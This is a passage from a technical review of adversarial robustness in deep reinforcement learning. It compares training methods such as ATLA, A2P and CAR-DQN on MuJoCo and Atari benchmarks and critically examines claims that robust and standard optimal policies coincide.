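| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO with penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
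| ATLA, no memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| PPO, LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA, LSTM and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The smoothness penalty lowered standard return much more here than in the 2020 results. The drop was 25% on Ant and 49% on HalfCheetah, both at a budget of 0.15 on normalised observations. Combining ATLA, memory and the penalty gave the highest robust return on all four tasks. Compared with ordinary PPO, the combination raised standard return by 4% on Hopper and lowered it by 6% to 14% on the other three.

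Part of that loss comes from the LSTM rather than from adversarial training. With ordinary training, an LSTM agent already earned 21% less than plain PPO on HalfCheetah and 38% less on Walker2d. Compared with that LSTM agent, the combined method had a higher standard return on three tasks and a 6% lower one on Ant. Each figure comes from a single agent, the one with median robustness out of 21, so differences of a few percent mean little. The LSTM did not make agents robust without ATLA, and when trained with plain PPO it still went backwards under attack on Ant and HalfCheetah.

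### Attacks on actions

When the attacker changes actions, the agent still observes the true state, but robustness can lower standard return for a different reason. Suppose a short path along a cliff gives a return of 1 and a longer path gives 0.8. If the attacker can push the agent off the cliff, the robust choice is the longer path, and standard return falls from 1 to 0.8.

The strength of the attacker during training then matters a great deal. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, train a second policy that proposes harmful actions and mix its action ā with the agent's own action a:

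$$a_{\text{mixed}}=(1-\epsilon)\,a+\epsilon\,\bar a .$$

With ε = 0.1, the executed motor command is 90% the policy's and 10% the adversary's, so an intended command of 0.5 and a hostile one of −1 combine to 0.35. Training with ε fixed at 0.2 clearly lowered average return on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while 0.01 had little effect. Policies trained at 0.2 usually handled changes in the robot's mass better. Average return generally fell as ε rose, but not steadily, so finding a good value by hand takes several training runs per task.

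A2P, a method from Liu and colleagues, adjusts ε during training. It tracks a moving average of the distance between the agent's own action and the hostile one. By the published formula, ε rises when the current distance is below that average and falls when it is above, which keeps the total disturbance from growing too large. On four MuJoCo tasks, A2P's training return mostly stayed close to that of SAC, the standard method it builds on, while a fixed ε gave lower returns. Liu and colleagues then tested each policy under 121 combinations of mass and friction, and A2P did best overall on all four tasks.

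These tests measure robustness to changed dynamics more than robustness to an attacker. Liu and colleagues define average performance as return with the adversarial perturbation present. If their training curves follow that definition, part of A2P's advantage may come from facing a weaker attacker. One experiment on Hopper did attack the observations, and return with the best setting fell from 3,043 to 2,621. Liu and colleagues give no figure for SAC under the same attack for comparison.

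### The claim that the two optima coincide

The two-state example has a conflict because the attacker can make a state look like one that needs a different action. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, assume the attacker can never do this. Let Q\*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Their consistency assumption requires that, for every state, the action that maximizes Q\* is the same in the true state and in all permitted false observations of it.

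Under this assumption, the best standard policy is also the best robust one. Whatever the attacker shows, the best standard policy π\* still picks the right action, so its robust return equals its standard return. For any other policy π,

$$\text{robust}(\pi)\ \le\ \text{standard}(\pi)\ \le\ \text{standard}(\pi^*)\ =\ \text{robust}(\pi^*).$$

The argument is the same as for consistent perturbations in classification. It is valid, so everything depends on the assumption.

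If the states form one connected region, the assumption implies that the same action is best in every state, so the agent does not need to observe the state at all. This is because any two states can be joined by a series of steps shorter than ε, and the assumption does not allow the best action to change at any step. A task that requires different actions in different states can satisfy the assumption only if its states fall into separate groups more than ε apart.

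Atari screens may come close to this. Li and colleagues use a perturbation budget of 1/255, which is one grey level per pixel, and an object that moves on the screen usually changes some pixels by far more. A body whose joint angles vary continuously has no such gaps between its states.

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced their earlier assumption with a restriction on the attacker, who may show only nearby states that have the same best action as the true one. The two optima then always coincide, but in the two-state example this is because the restriction forbids the swap that causes the loss. Li and colleagues argue that the restriction hardly matters in complex tasks, because the excluded cases have a volume of around ε^d in d dimensions.

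That estimate works for isolated exceptional points, but a boundary between two actions is normally a surface. Take a square room of side 1 in which the best action is "left" in one half and "right" in the other. With ε = 0.05, the attacker can change the best action within 0.05 of the dividing line, which is 10% of the room. The formula would give about ε² = 0.25%. Volume is also a poor guide to how often the agent visits those states. A controller that balances a pole, for example, spends most of its time near the point where the best push changes direction.

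A weaker claim does survive. Suppose Q\* changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. If the agent sees s′ instead of s and takes the best action a′ for s′, then

$$Q^*(s,a')\ \ge\ Q^*(s',a')-L\varepsilon\ \ge\ Q^*(s',a^*)-L\varepsilon\ \ge\ Q^*(s,a^*)-2L\varepsilon ,$$

where a\* is the best action for s. Each mistake costs at most 2Lε, and a whole run at most 2Lε/(1 − γ). Near an ordinary boundary the two actions are almost equally good, so confusing them does little harm. The two optima are then nearly the same. They come apart when neighbouring states have very different consequences, as at the edge of a cliff, or when many small losses add up. With γ = 0.99 the bound is 200Lε.

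### Robust Q-learning on Atari

Ordinary DQN agents fail badly under attack, even if the best standard policy is already robust. Li and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training, which makes the average error of the estimated Q-values small, whereas robustness requires the largest error to be small. For example, states might lie on a line from 0 to 1, with strips of width 0.001 at intervals of 0.1 where the agent prefers the wrong action. Only 1% of states are affected and standard return barely suffers, but an attacker with ε = 0.05 can reach a strip from any state.

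Their method, CAR-DQN, computes the usual training target from the true transition. It then requires the network to match that target at the worst permitted observation, and it gives extra weight to the samples with the largest errors. The target does the job of a label here. The table gives standard return and then return under a ten-step PGD attack:

| Game | Ordinary DQN | Smoothness penalty | CAR-DQN | CAR-DQN, equal weights |
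|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 20.6 / 20.7 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 33.3 / 33.2 | 31.5 / 30.9 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 / 22 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 1,356 / 1,357 | 1,326 / 1,316 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 / 0 | 46,372 / 44,960 | 49,500 / 48,230 | 40,890 / 36,760 |

CAR-DQN loses almost no return under this attack, and its standard return is at least as high as ordinary DQN's except for a small drop on Freeway. The robust agents had 4.5 million more training steps than the standard network they started from, which may explain some of the gain on RoadRunner. A stronger attack could also lower the second figure in each cell. But the network's bounds guarantee that no permitted attack can change the chosen action in roughly 95% to 98% of frames, so a stronger attack could change it only in the few that remain.

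The last column casts doubt on part of the explanation. Averaging over the samples with equal weights removes the emphasis on the largest error, yet most of the robustness remains. All the robust agents, unlike ordinary DQN, search for the worst observation around each state. Giving more weight to the largest error improves the results, most of all on RoadRunner.

The 2025 paper extends the method to PPO and to continuous control in MuJoCo. Its theorem on the two optima assumes a finite set of actions, so good results in continuous control would not confirm the theorem.

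### Too little data, lost information or failed training

The 2019 explanation applies only when a policy can be both robust and optimal and the model can represent it, but there is too little data to find it. Atari with a perturbation budget of 1/255 plausibly meets the first two conditions. The smoothness penalty lowered the Freeway score by 3.9 points and CAR-DQN lowered it by only 0.6, so most of the larger drop was avoidable. A shortage of data could explain this, but a poorly chosen training loss could explain it equally well. Training both kinds of agent on increasing amounts of the same recorded experience, and checking whether the gap in standard return closes, could distinguish the two explanations.

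The explanation fits continuous control less well. In the staircase problem, the extra constraints are true because the correct output is the same across each perturbation set. A smoothness penalty on a walking robot falsely assumes that nearly the same action is best in states whose best actions differ, and more experience would not make that constraint harmless. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues found that the largest penalty they tried cut standard return to 1,436, less than half the return of ordinary PPO.

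In the grid world, the agent had an exact table and the best possible standard policy, so neither a small sample nor a poor network can explain its failure. The attacker removed information, and memory restored some of it. Choosing between policies during operation may also help. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 defence that adapts at test time by drawing on a family of policies. Such an agent could trust its observations until something suggested an attack, so caution would lower its performance only after that point. By contrast, plain adversarial training collapsed on Walker2d and Humanoid because training and exploration failed, since ordinary agents did well under the same kind of attack.

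The closest parallel to the 2019 result may be in work by Korkmaz, a critic of current robust training methods. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Korkmaz cites earlier evidence that certified adversarial training limits how well policies generalise, and criticises such studies for not explaining why. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), Korkmaz also questions whether the usual perturbation sets capture robustness at all. According to Li and colleagues, Korkmaz found that even leading robust Atari agents, including those trained with the smoothness penalty, remain sensitive to some directions of change that do not depend on the policy. High returns under PGD at 1/255 may therefore overstate how well these agents would cope with other changes to the screen.
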